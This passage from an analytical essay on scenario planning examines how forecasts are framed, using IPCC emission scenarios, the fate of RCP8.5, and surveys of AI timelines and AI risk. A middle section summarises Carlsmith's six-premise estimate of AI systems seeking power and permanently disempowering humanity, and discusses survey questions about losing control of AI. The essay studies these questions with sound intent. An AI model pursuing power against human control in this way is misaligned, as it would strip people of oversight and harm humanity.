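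A preference for flexibility makes sense for anyone who takes several different futures seriously. However, the experts read in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. No control group spent a day discussing the same investments without scenarios, so the discussion itself might have made the experts more cautious. The experts never stated the probability of any scenario, so these workshops provide no evidence that scenarios made particular futures seem more likely.

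### Choosing without changing the probabilities

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) did include a comparison group. The researchers asked participants to recommend a fishery management strategy that would meet several objectives under great uncertainty. Both groups used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many different strategies, but one group's version presented the future through scenarios and the other's through forecasts.

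Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform reasonably well across the whole range of possible futures. The researchers attribute this largely to the group's extra attention to worst cases.

This need not conflict with the finding that Newby-Clark's students ignored their worst cases, because the students were saying what they expected to happen, while the fishery participants were choosing what to do. People can plan for an outcome they don't expect, as the manager did when she planned for moderate progress although she thought it unlikely. In an invented example, an ambitious strategy yields 100 tonnes of fish in normal conditions and 10 if the stock collapses, while a cautious one yields 80 and 60. If the chance of collapse is 20%, the ambitious strategy has the higher average yield, 82 tonnes compared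 with 76. The cautious strategy has the higher average only if the chance of collapse is above about 29%.

Someone who switches from the ambitious strategy to the cautious one after reading scenarios may now believe that a collapse is more than 29% likely, which could be an inflated probability of the kind Tetlock found. Or she may still think it is 20% likely but have decided that avoiding a disastrous year is worth giving up six tonnes of average yield, which is the kind of effect scenario planners want. To know which happened, a researcher would also have to ask her how likely she thinks a collapse is.

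## Climate emission scenarios published without probabilities

Most experiments on scenarios last between a few minutes and a day, but climate researchers and officials have worked with the same few scenario sets for years at a time, and published work documents how they used them. They need scenarios because projecting warming requires assumptions about future greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on population, economic growth, technology and policy as far ahead as 2100.

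### Forty scenarios and no best guess

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 emission scenarios from six modelling teams. Each scenario followed one of four storylines, named A1, A2, B1 and B2, and the scenarios for each storyline formed a family. The IPCC divided the A1 family into three groups, in which the world's energy came mainly from fossil fuels, mainly from other sources, or from a balance of the two. The other three families formed one group each, which made six groups in total, and the IPCC chose one scenario to illustrate each group.

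The IPCC's writers assigned no probabilities to their emission scenarios. The IPCC summary says that there is "no single central or 'best guess' scenario" and calls all the scenario groups "equally sound". Another IPCC summary explains that the writers left out the outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios found in earlier research, so they had made some judgment about which futures deserved attention.

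In 2007 the US Climate Change Science Program published *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review of how people make and use such scenarios. It traces the decision to omit probabilities partly to Shell. The IPCC's authors had adopted Shell's method, which starts from storylines. When critics complained, the authors explained that "equally sound" didn't mean "equally likely", but they didn't say what it did mean.

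### The dispute of 2001

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, one of the critics, argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. The IPCC (2007) later summarised his side's reasoning that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases.

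Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. They argued that social futures don't allow meaningful probabilities. Experts dispute or don't know which models and assumptions apply, so any probabilities experts give may misrepresent how uncertain the future is.

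Users did what Schneider's side had predicted. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many needed probabilities for their own studies and assumed some. They based these on counts of scenarios or spread the probability evenly over the whole range of emissions. In July 2001, for example, two climate scientists projecting future warming gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight.

These users made a method of the tendency to assign equal probabilities, so their answers depended on how the IPCC had grouped the scenarios. If the four families are equally likely, A1 gets 25% and its fossil-fuel group about 8%. If the six groups are equally likely, A1 gets 50% and its fossil-fuel group about 17%. Both figures double only because the IPCC split A1 into three groups and did not split the other families.

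Experts might not have done much better, because it isn't obvious what the probability of a scenario would refer to. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, points out that a scenario is a single line through all the values that emissions and other quantities could take. The future has practically no chance of following that line exactly, as Wright and Goodwin said of detailed scenarios, but a region around the line does have a probability. It makes sense to ask how likely emissions in 2100 are to exceed the 30 billion tonnes of carbon in scenario A2, but not how likely A2 itself is. The note calls this the only strictly correct argument against assigning probabilities to the scenarios and says that, as far as its authors know, the IPCC's team never used it.

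The right probability also depends on who will use it. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall should allow for the chance that governments will cut emissions, but a government deciding whether to cut them can't. If it assumes that high emissions are unlikely because governments will act, and concludes that it doesn't need to act, it contradicts that assumption. *Global-Change Scenarios* therefore recommends that scenarios for decisions about emissions keep the extreme paths, even if people planning sea walls could reasonably ignore them.

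The review finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario set mainly projects one quantity and weakest when it consists of complex stories. The IPCC's developers started with stories, but most users took the emission figures and made little or no use of the storylines. The review therefore suggests that the developers may have had a responsibility to say more about how likely different emission levels were.

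### Do storylines make people overconfident?

In 2008 the energy and climate policy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that the more detail a storyline contains, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to imagine other routes to the same outcome. As a result, scenarios that planners meant to broaden people's view of the future would narrow it. Morgan and Keith proposed scenarios that each cover a range of possible outcomes, so that experts could assign probabilities to them.

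Their argument rests on experiments such as those on the conjunction fallacy and the fault tree, not on tests of people who had read the IPCC's storylines. Keith had also helped write *Global-Change Scenarios*, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

Energy forecasters have a poor record. The workshop note describes forecasts of US energy use in 2000 that analysts made between 1960 and 1980, and even the fairly wide ranges missed the true figure. This shows that forecasters were overconfident, but not that storylines made them so. Innovations Report's *Overconfidence leads to bias in climate change estimations* describes a study by Keller and his colleagues, who found that past emission scenarios could miss as much as 40% of a probabilistic projection, including many unlikely outcomes. The reliability of that figure depends on the model used to make the projection.

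Adding extreme scenarios would widen the range, but readers may take them too seriously. *Global-Change Scenarios* gives the example of a coastal study that includes a five-metre rise in sea level from the loss of an ice sheet. Readers might overestimate the probability of such a rise because it is vivid, or because they assume the authors would have included it only if it were likely.

In 2003, consultants at the Global Business Network wrote a worst-case climate story for the US defence department. It described abrupt cooling after 2010, food shortages and 400 million migrants by 2020. The consultants acknowledged that it pushed the boundaries of plausibility. A London newspaper then claimed to have obtained the story secretly, and later coverage suggested that officials had suppressed it because it called for more urgent action on climate change. The press had presented a speculative exercise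 as an official secret, but nobody measured how likely readers thought the story was.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 researchers introduced four new pathways for climate models. Under the highest, RCP8.5, the world would warm by nearly 5°C by 2100. RCP8.5's creators meant it to represent a "very high baseline emission scenario", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*.

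Climate researchers use "baseline" for any scenario without additional efforts to limit climate change, whether or not they expect it to happen. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) place RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of the many baselines that existed in 2011, and note that some had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, one of the lower pathways.

About nine in ten of the available scenarios had emissions below the 90th percentile, but that doesn't mean the world had a 10% chance of emitting more. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that published scenarios often borrow from one another, so counting them is a poor way to measure probability.

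Still, RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that came from a scenario without climate policy, so it was an obvious choice for researchers who wanted to compare a world that cut its emissions with one that didn't. Strong warming is also convenient to study because its effects stand out from natural variation in the weather. Hausfather and colleagues put part of the blame on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) reported that both scientific and popular writers widely described RCP8.5 as business as usual.

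Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 required global carbon dioxide emissions to triple by 2100 and coal use to grow fivefold. But clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. In 2017, other researchers had questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this.

In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate scientist Michael Mann called the argument misleading and criticised it for resembling an earlier piece by Hausfather, which had put warming under business as usual at about 3°C when the usual range was 3 to 5°C. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy maintained in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020) that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading". Earlier that year they had argued that total emissions since 2005 had followed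 it closely. That is a fair defence of using RCP8.5 for the next few decades, but it is little evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ most later in the century.

Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". He was partly right, because a modeller who calculates the effects of RCP8.5 gets the same result whatever it is called. But the phrase can mean either "without new climate policy" or "what we expect to happen", and a reader who takes the second meaning will wrongly think RCP8.5 is the expected outcome. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, an article about this dispute, still describes RCP8.5 as a glimpse of a "business as usual" world.

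The choice of baseline also changes how much progress the world seems to have made. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. They estimate about 4.5°C under RCP8.5, so anyone who uses it as the baseline will credit policy and technology with preventing 1.7°C. With the average scenario without climate policy as the baseline, which leads to about 3.5°C, the difference is only 0.7°C. Both differences are estimates, because nobody can observe how much warming would have happened otherwise.

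### Retirement in 2026

The scenario set for the next IPCC report has no equivalent of RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that emissions this high have become implausible, citing the cost of renewables, new climate policies and recent emissions. Their seven scenarios have names such as "High", "Medium" and "Very Low". According to Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026), the highest of the final versions, which appeared in July, contained less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5.

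President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, replied that researchers replace their scenarios in every round of modelling and had planned this replacement for years. Trump was treating a scenario as a failed forecast, a mistake made easier because the scenario had been called "business as usual" for years. The change does not rule out severe warming. Hausfather and colleagues give a range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C for the medium scenario, because scientists are also unsure how strongly the climate will respond to emissions.

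Twenty-five years after the dispute began, climate scenario authors still give no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that probabilistic projections require subjective judgments that the research community doesn't widely share. But they now define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. This gives users a rough ranking, which the scenarios of 2000 didn't offer.

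### A default at the top of the range

Many people settled on RCP8.5, the highest of four emission pathways, which doesn't fit the planners' claim that readers settle on the middle scenario. McKinsey recommends using at least four scenarios to prevent that. RCP8.5's "business as usual" label and its usefulness in research seem to have influenced people more than its position in the set.

Users of the 2000 scenarios didn't consistently choose the middle either. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that most studies used only two or three of the 40. The most popular were at first A2 and B2, and later A2 and B1, which lie near opposite ends of the emissions range. But the scientists behind Britain's official *Climate change projections* (2010) ran their detailed regional model only with the medium scenario.

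None of this evidence is experimental. Like a manager who plans for a middle scenario, a researcher can use RCP8.5 without believing that it is likely, perhaps because she wants results comparable with those of colleagues who used it.

### What carries over to AI

If an AI scenario is published without a probability, people who need one will probably supply their own, as they have for climate scenarios. An economist who wants to estimate the average effect of AI on wages from three scenarios has to weight them, and one third each is the easiest choice. Labels such as "current trends continue" carry the same risk as "business as usual", because readers could take them as either an assumption or an expectation. The climate record makes these problems likely for AI scenarios, but nobody has shown that leaving out probabilities causes them in that field.

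The remedy of attaching probabilities to ranges is harder to apply to AI scenarios than to climate scenarios, which can be reduced to tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI scenarios have no single number to divide into ranges, so a survey would have to pick one measurable part, such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

A forecast could also influence AI more directly than it influences emissions. *Global-Change Scenarios* argues that emission scenarios could affect their own probability only if they strongly influenced their users and those users strongly influenced global emissions. Hardly anyone has that much influence over emissions, but a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and some of the people who read AI scenarios work there. If a scenario persuaded them to speed up or slow down, its own probability would change.

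Researchers can compare emissions with a pathway every year, yet RCP8.5 lasted 15 years before it was retired. Many AI scenarios describe 2030, so there is much less time to correct a misleading label before people act on it, although people will also find out much sooner whether the scenario came true.

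## The same AI question asked in different forms

Most of the experiments described so far were not about AI. A few researchers have gathered more direct evidence by asking people the same question about AI in more than one form. They varied the wording of an event, the kind of number people had to supply, or the number of steps in an argument, but none varied a set of scenarios. It is often doubtful whether the forms they compared mean the same thing.

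### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the October 2023 round. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

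The researchers asked random subsets of these people different questions. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (1,714 usable answers). Another was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply (774 usable answers). For both, the researchers told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. They fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and noted the year in which the average reached 50%.

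| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) supplied the first row, which is based on answers from 352 researchers. The latest of these surveys is three years old, and AI has since reached some milestones sooner than the 2023 respondents predicted, including those in mathematical research, which they put more than 20 years away. The gap between the columns is still informative because it appeared in every round. It is also much larger than the 13-year shift in the date for tasks between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched.

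The two dates are in the wrong order. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the automation of all occupations can't come later than the automation of all tasks. It might come sooner, since some tasks belong to no occupation. As with the forecasters in Istanbul, each person answered only one version of the question and had no chance to notice the conflict.

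Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they list several possibilities. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would actually replace everyone. In either of the last two cases, the questions meant different things to respondents, so the dates don't conflict.

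The missing instruction is unlikely to explain much by itself. Among people who answered with probabilities, the median chance of machines doing every task within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of their doing every occupation within 50 years was 10%. A person who held both beliefs should give the occupations at least a 50% chance within 50 years if science continues undisrupted. Her overall figure could be as low as 10% only if she thought undisrupted science was at most 20% likely, since 20% of 50% is 10%. She would then have to think a major disruption at least 80% likely, which seems far too pessimistic for a typical AI researcher.

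The preceding questions may have mattered more. Respondents in the occupation group first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. Unpacking an event usually leads people to think of ways it could happen, but these questions led them to think of ways it could be delayed. Asking the occupation question without the earlier ones would show how much they contributed. Because the comparison changes the wording, the instructions and the preceding questions all at once, it shows that expert forecasts depend on how a question is presented, but not which change was responsible.

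Readers usually see only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the one for tasks and one gave both. He proposes pooling the two sets of answers with equal weight. Together with some other changes of method, this puts the 50% point at 2073.

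A pooled figure would stop people from choosing the date they prefer, but it depends on which questions the survey included. If AI Impacts added a second version of the task question and gave all three questions equal weight, the pooled date would move earlier without anyone changing their mind. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might instead call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

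A cleaner comparison in the same survey keeps the event fixed. The researchers randomly gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the milestone was within each. For machines able to do every task, the first group's answers reached a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group's at 34.

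The individual answers show the same doubling. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median respondent who estimated years gave 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. The median respondent who estimated probabilities gave 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years.

The form of the question also affects forecasts for nearer milestones. When asked how likely it was that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among people asked for the year in which this would become 50% likely, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

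The pull towards equal shares doesn't explain the difference. Half of those who supplied years put the 50% point for every task within 20 years, so if the two forms agreed, the median probability for 20 years would be 50%. Equal shares would also give 50%, whether respondents divide the future into two periods (within 20 years or later) or into the four that the three dates mark off. A pull towards equal shares would therefore leave the median at 50%, but the median answer was 30%.

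Perhaps one form makes it easier to express doubt that the event will happen. People asked for probabilities can type 0% for every period, while people asked for the year in which the event becomes 90% likely have to accept that it is coming, unless they type "never", as a few did. This is a guess, and it would not explain why even the 10% point came later.

The published date of 2047 gives equal weight to both forms. If the survey had used only one form, the date would have been about 2040 or about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. They also asked about 39 narrower tasks in both forms, so researchers could compare the two forms' accuracy as AI achieves those tasks.

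In a third, indirect method, the survey's respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years, close to the earlier of the two direct forecasts. But this method assumes steady progress and concerns one area at a time, so it can't show which form of the question is better.

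Some wording changes had no visible effect. When the researchers added work on bias to a list of examples of AI safety research, people's views on how much priority such research deserved stayed about the same.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the effect of supplying probabilities appeared in 2022 and 2023, as it had in 2016. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also used both forms. AI Impacts ran a survey in 2024 as well, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 described the results as "coming soon".

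This is the best evidence that the form of a question alone can shift forecasts about AI, because the two groups' questions differed only in which number of each pair was missing. But the comparison is about dates, and scenarios may not have an effect of the same size.

### A narrower catastrophe judged more likely

AI Impacts also wrote three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and showed each respondent one of them.

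| Cause named in the question | Respondents in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction. People might also use AI they fully control to build weapons. The probability of extinction from loss of control should therefore be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general, but both its median and its mean are higher. A rough calculation from the published spread of answers suggests that chance would produce such a difference in means less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had far fewer answers to these questions, but its means differed in the same direction, at 15.7% for AI advances in general and 20.5%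 for loss of control.

This looks like the conjunction error from Istanbul, with AI researchers in place of political forecasters. The third version adds a deadline, which narrows the event without suggesting how it could happen. Its mean is lower than the first version's, as it should be.

AI Impacts emphasises that the answers agree, because the median is at least 5% in every version. That is a fair point about the general level of concern, but the difference between versions matters more to someone comparing risks, who might conclude from these medians that loss of control is more dangerous than all AI risks combined.

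Respondents also divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome from human-level AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey gave human extinction as an example of the worst kind. The mean probability for that kind was 9%, but it should be at least as high as the 16.2% in the first row, because the category is broader than extinction and the question assumed that human-level AI would exist.

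Requiring five answers to total 100% may have lowered the highest estimates. The median was 5% in both forms, though, and a general pull towards equal shares (20% in one form and 50% in the other) would probably have made the medians differ too. Some respondents may also not consider a permanent loss of human power extremely bad, in which case the two questions were about different outcomes.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

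The largest difference appears in a 2023 report on existential risks by Karger and other researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question called for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it called for an answer of the form "1 in X" and included examples of unlikely events.

The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues cite the result as a warning about their own survey, describing it as a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude in estimates of the risk from AI. Superforecasters in the same report gave a median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Even the superforecasters' figure, which covers only one cause of extinction, is 57,000 times the public's lower answer for all causes.

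The second version changed both the kind of number people had to give and the information they received, and each change could lower the answer. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the smallest above zero is 1 in 100, while X can be as large as a person likes. The examples may also suggest what sort of answer the researchers expect, as the ranges of hours did in the experiments on television viewing. AI Impacts mentions one of the examples, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Someone who reads it may reason that extinction is much less likely and choose a number in the millions.

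To separate the effects, a researcher would need two more groups, one that sees the examples but answers in percentages and one that answers "1 in X" without examples. If the examples alone lowered the answers, a list of more likely events might raise them.

One of the institute's researchers, speaking unofficially, has objected to calling this a framing effect. The researcher sees this as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, whereas framing is mainly about how a question is phrased. Percentages might work badly for a risk of one in a million and perfectly well for a scenario with a probability of around 30%. If so, the result is only weak evidence about the survey question with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

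According to a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about another of the institute's surveys, psychology uses the term "framing effect" more strictly, for effects of presenting the same information in different ways. The lightning example adds information, so the test would not measure a framing effect in this sense.

The objection is right that nobody should expect a 750,000-fold effect on a probability of 30%. But a coarse scale can't fully explain the 5%. AI Impacts points out that a person who believes in a risk of 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Rounding seems unlikely to get her to 5%. It seems more likely that many people had no settled number in mind and worked one out from cues in the question. If so, they had no prior estimate for a better scale to measure.

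AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own survey, because the researchers it surveyed are more used to numbers. It adds that the effect has, as far as it knows, appeared only once, and that the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable. It also argues that if comparisons with other rare events really changed minds, people who have thought hard about AI would have come across them and lowered their estimates of extinction risk, but their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. This last argument is weaker than the others, because people who are already worried about AI probably think about it more.

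### Six premises and a product

A forecaster can also split one question into several, estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the risk that AI systems escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy.

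Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
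| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

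Small changes to the premises can double the result. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45% changes none of them by more than ten percentage points, but it brings the product to 9.7%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't make the result any more certain than the numbers that went into it.

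### The multiple stage fallacy

People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, but they may underestimate it when they judge each step separately and multiply the probabilities. In what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, a forecaster breaks an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and ends up with a product that is too low. Carlsmith discusses three ways he could have made this mistake.

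One problem is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the time premise 5 matters, AI systems have already caused over a trillion dollars of damage, so precautions have failed badly. A forecaster who still pictures today's world will underestimate the probability of the next failure.

Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of three safeguards has a 10% chance of failing if it is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard, so each has a 50% chance of failing overall. A forecaster who treats the failures as unrelated multiplies the three 50% chances together and concludes that all three safeguards have a 12.5% chance of failing. The correct figure is 36.5%, the average of 0.1% (all three fail in the easy case) and 72.9% (all three fail in the hard case). Her estimate is too low because once one safeguard fails, control is probably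 hard, which makes the others more likely to fail too.

A larger number of premises can also lower the final estimate by itself. Many people are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. If they give 90% to each of ten steps that are in fact certain, the product is only 35%. Unpacking lowers the estimate too, because each added premise points out another way for the catastrophe not to happen.

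Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a company might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk of this kind of catastrophe. This possibility justifies a much higher estimate only if such alternative routes are likely, and he says he would be a lot less worried if any of his premises turned out to be false.

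His main reply to the objection is that a short argument has the opposite weakness. Some events do require many things to happen, and someone who forecasts the catastrophe directly may overlook how many things have to go wrong. The fact that multiplication can mislead people doesn't make a direct guess better.

Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises. He gave 65% to the systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to a catastrophe following. Multiplied together, these again give about 5%. He then reversed both versions, so that each premise described a way for things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

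This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions and admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The exercise shows that one careful person can express the same belief in four ways. To find out whether the number of premises changes what people believe, a researcher would have to give each version to a separate group that had never seen the others, and ask another group the question directly.

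The closest direct answers come from AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. Their median probability for losing control of AI was 10%, twice Carlsmith's original product. The multiple stage fallacy would predict a difference in that direction, but the researchers' question had no deadline, while Carlsmith's stopped at 2070, and they were different people with different views of AI. Superforecasters also answered directly, and their 0.38% is far below Carlsmith's product, but they were forecasting literal extinction, which is narrower than a permanent loss of power. Neither comparison can show whether multiplying made Carlsmith's estimate too low.

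## Slow, moderate and rapid: surveys of AI progress by 2030

Two recent surveys, both involving researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts and the public to judge almost identical sets of AI scenarios. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, that answers new questions every month. LEAP includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. They first judged the scenarios in the summer of 2025. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

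Neither team compared different scenario sets, so these surveys did not test how presentation affects answers. But critics have examined the question closely, and LEAP's later questions provide a partial check on the answers.

### What respondents read

Each scenario takes up several paragraphs and covers five fields.

| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people | Automated labs, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months, and creates new cancer cures |
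| Problem-solving | Handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all freelance software jobs that take up to 5 days | No freelance software engineer outperforms AI |
| Creativity | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Prize-quality novels and albums |
| Agency | Well-defined assistant tasks of up to an hour | Business projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing company or film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
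| Robotics | Loads a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Loads a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | Does the dishes in any home in the world, and fixes the plumbing |

An ability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's pay.

Respondents divided 100% among the three scenarios and had no "none of these" option. Under the "best matching" instruction, any future outside the range they cover counts towards the nearest scenario.

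Both teams asked indirectly how likely each kind of progress was. Karger and colleagues had respondents imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched the world. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. In LEAP's first wave, respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would choose each scenario.

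### Moderate first in every group

LEAP panellists judged the scenarios again in February 2026, in an abridged version of the economic survey. Karger and colleagues compare the median answers from the two samples:

| Group (number in economic survey, in LEAP) | Economic survey: slow | Moderate | Rapid | LEAP: slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69, 54) | 39.9% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
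| AI experts (52, 126) | 30% | 50% | 15% | 20% | 55% | 23% |
| Computer scientists (none, 51) | – | – | – | 25% | 51.4% | 15% |
| Superforecasters (38, 55) | 40.5% | 46% | 10% | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| General public (401, 706) | 30% | 45% | 19% | 28% | 49% | 20% |

Medians for separate answers needn't add up to 100%. The averages are similar to the medians. In the economic survey, Karger and colleagues report that economists gave the moderate scenario an average probability of 47% and the rapid scenario 14%.

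The two groups of economists gave the moderate scenario the same median probability, but their medians for the rapid scenario were 10% and 20%. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in who was surveyed and when could explain such gaps. LEAP recruited economists who work on AI, while the other sample also included prominent economists and specialists in growth. The LEAP wave ran in February and early March, while some people in the other survey answered as early as October.

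### Belief, the middle and equal shares

In every group in both samples, at least three quarters of respondents gave rapid 30% or less, so most did not split their answers equally, which would have given each scenario 33%. A partial pull towards equal shares (the ignorance prior) cannot explain why moderate came first either, because it draws every answer towards one third and makes any lead smaller.

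Presenting three scenarios could still have inflated the figure for rapid. Suppose a respondent's answers are a weighted average of equal shares and her own beliefs. If equal shares have weight *w*, they contribute *w*/3 to each answer. If she answers 10% for rapid, *w* can be at most 0.3, in which case the entire 10% comes from equal shares. An answer of 20% allows a weight of up to 0.6. So equal shares can't have been the only influence on the low figures for rapid, but they could have been a substantial one.

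A pull towards the middle fits the moderate scenario's lead better. The scenario text describes it as "this middle-of-the-road future", which respondents may have taken as a hint about what was normal, as people did with the middle of the scale in the experiments on television viewing.

The simplest explanation is that most people looked at the evidence and thought moderate progress the most likely. The agreement between so many groups is weaker support for this than it seems, because the groups didn't answer independently. As part of the question, Karger and colleagues told respondents what LEAP's experts had predicted the previous summer, which was that, on average, 29.8% of panellists would choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The median of 50% for moderate is close to the 47.9% respondents had just read. They didn't copy the whole forecast, since most of them gave rapid less than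 22%, but it was sensible to take some notice of it, and anyone who did made the two surveys more alike. The LEAP panellists who answered in February also belonged to the panel that had produced the earlier forecast.

The best-match instruction can also put moderate first even when respondents are unbiased and don't think moderate progress is especially likely. Suppose a respondent thinks that each of the five fields is equally likely to progress slowly, moderately or rapidly, independently of the others. There are then 243 equally likely combinations. If she averages the five speeds in each combination and picks the nearest scenario, 201 combinations count as moderate, 21 as slow and 21 as rapid, so she would give moderate 83%. If she thought instead that all five fields would progress at the same speed, she would give moderate 33%. Real beliefs probably lie between these extremes, so a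 figure of around 50% for moderate is unsurprising even from someone with no view about which speed is most likely.

This last effect is legitimate, because mixed futures are closest to the middle scenario. But "50% moderate" is not a forecast of moderate progress in each field.

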